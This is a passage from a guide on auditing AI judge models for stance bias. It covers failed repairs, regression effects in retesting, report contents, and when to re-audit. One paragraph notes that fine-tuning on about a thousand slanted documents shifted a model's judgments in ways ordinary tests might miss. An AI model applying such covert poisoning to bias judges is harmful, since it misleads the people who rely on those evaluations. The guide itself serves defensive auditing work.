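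Yin and colleagues show that a fix can transfer badly. They tested a separate model that earlier researchers had trained to detect four biases and give the judge feedback. On three new biases, this feedback made the judges less accurate in 5 of 9 cases. It also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers changed, even though the model had been trained to detect position bias. Gemma 4's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

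Retesting only the topics with the largest gaps creates a different problem. Suppose the stance effect is 0.5 overall, and the auditor selects topics with an average gap of 3. With the values of t, w and s used to plan the sample size, about 42% of the variation between measured gaps comes from lasting differences between topics. New memos on the selected topics would then have an expected gap of

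$$0.5+0.42\times(3-0.5)=1.55$$

The gap would fall by almost half without any repair. Running the old judge on the new memos as well would show this.

### What the report should contain

An audit report should give another auditor enough information to repeat the work and check the conclusion. It should include:

- The exact judge version, settings, instructions and rubric, and the dates of the calls.
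- Every topic chosen before scoring, the judge's prior on each, and the reason for dropping any topic.
- The method used to write the answers, the results of the checks on them, and enough examples for readers to judge the match themselves.
- The smallest effect of interest, the stance effect with its interval, and the number of topics and pairs. For advice whose quality depends on its position, the report should give the range and the assumption behind it.
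- The variation between topics, the order effect, the noise floor and the quality gap for each stance.
- The number of ties, refusals and unreadable replies, and the rule for handling them.
- For a panel, the number of judges and the correlation between their errors.
- For a repair, the results for both versions on the new topics, and a list of the test material that the developer had seen.

The rule for scoring unreadable replies can affect the result. In a debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairing the smallest Qwen3 judge with stronger judges raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points. But the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not save the original replies. They therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

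Publishing every pair makes the audit easier to check, but developers may then train future judges on those pairs. The auditor can publish most of the pairs and keep the rest private for later tests.

### When to repeat the audit

A new model version needs a new audit, even if the developer calls the change minor. Yang and colleagues found that the largest Qwen3 judge they tested was more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar (67.8% versus 46.3%) but slightly less accurate on PandaLM, another set of answer pairs (76.9% versus 77.9%). Improvement on one task is therefore weak evidence about performance on others, including stance-swap audits.

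A judge also needs a new audit after further training. The stance gap in Tulu-3 grew between training stages, and training on about a thousand documents changed OLMo's ratings of arguments about an invented man. Zahraei and colleagues warn that training a judge on documents praising a company could have the same effect, and that ordinary capability tests might not detect it. A company that fine-tunes a judge on its own strategy papers should therefore check whether the judge now favours that strategy.

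Changing the rubric, scoring format, reasoning setting, language or topics can also alter the stance effect. For small changes, the auditor can first run the old and new versions on a fixed set of stance pairs and quality controls. If either the stance effect or the quality gap might have changed by more than the agreed margin, a full audit is needed. The auditor should also run this set on a schedule, because a hosted model can change while keeping the same name. If the old version is no longer available, its saved scores are the only baseline, which is another reason to keep every reply.
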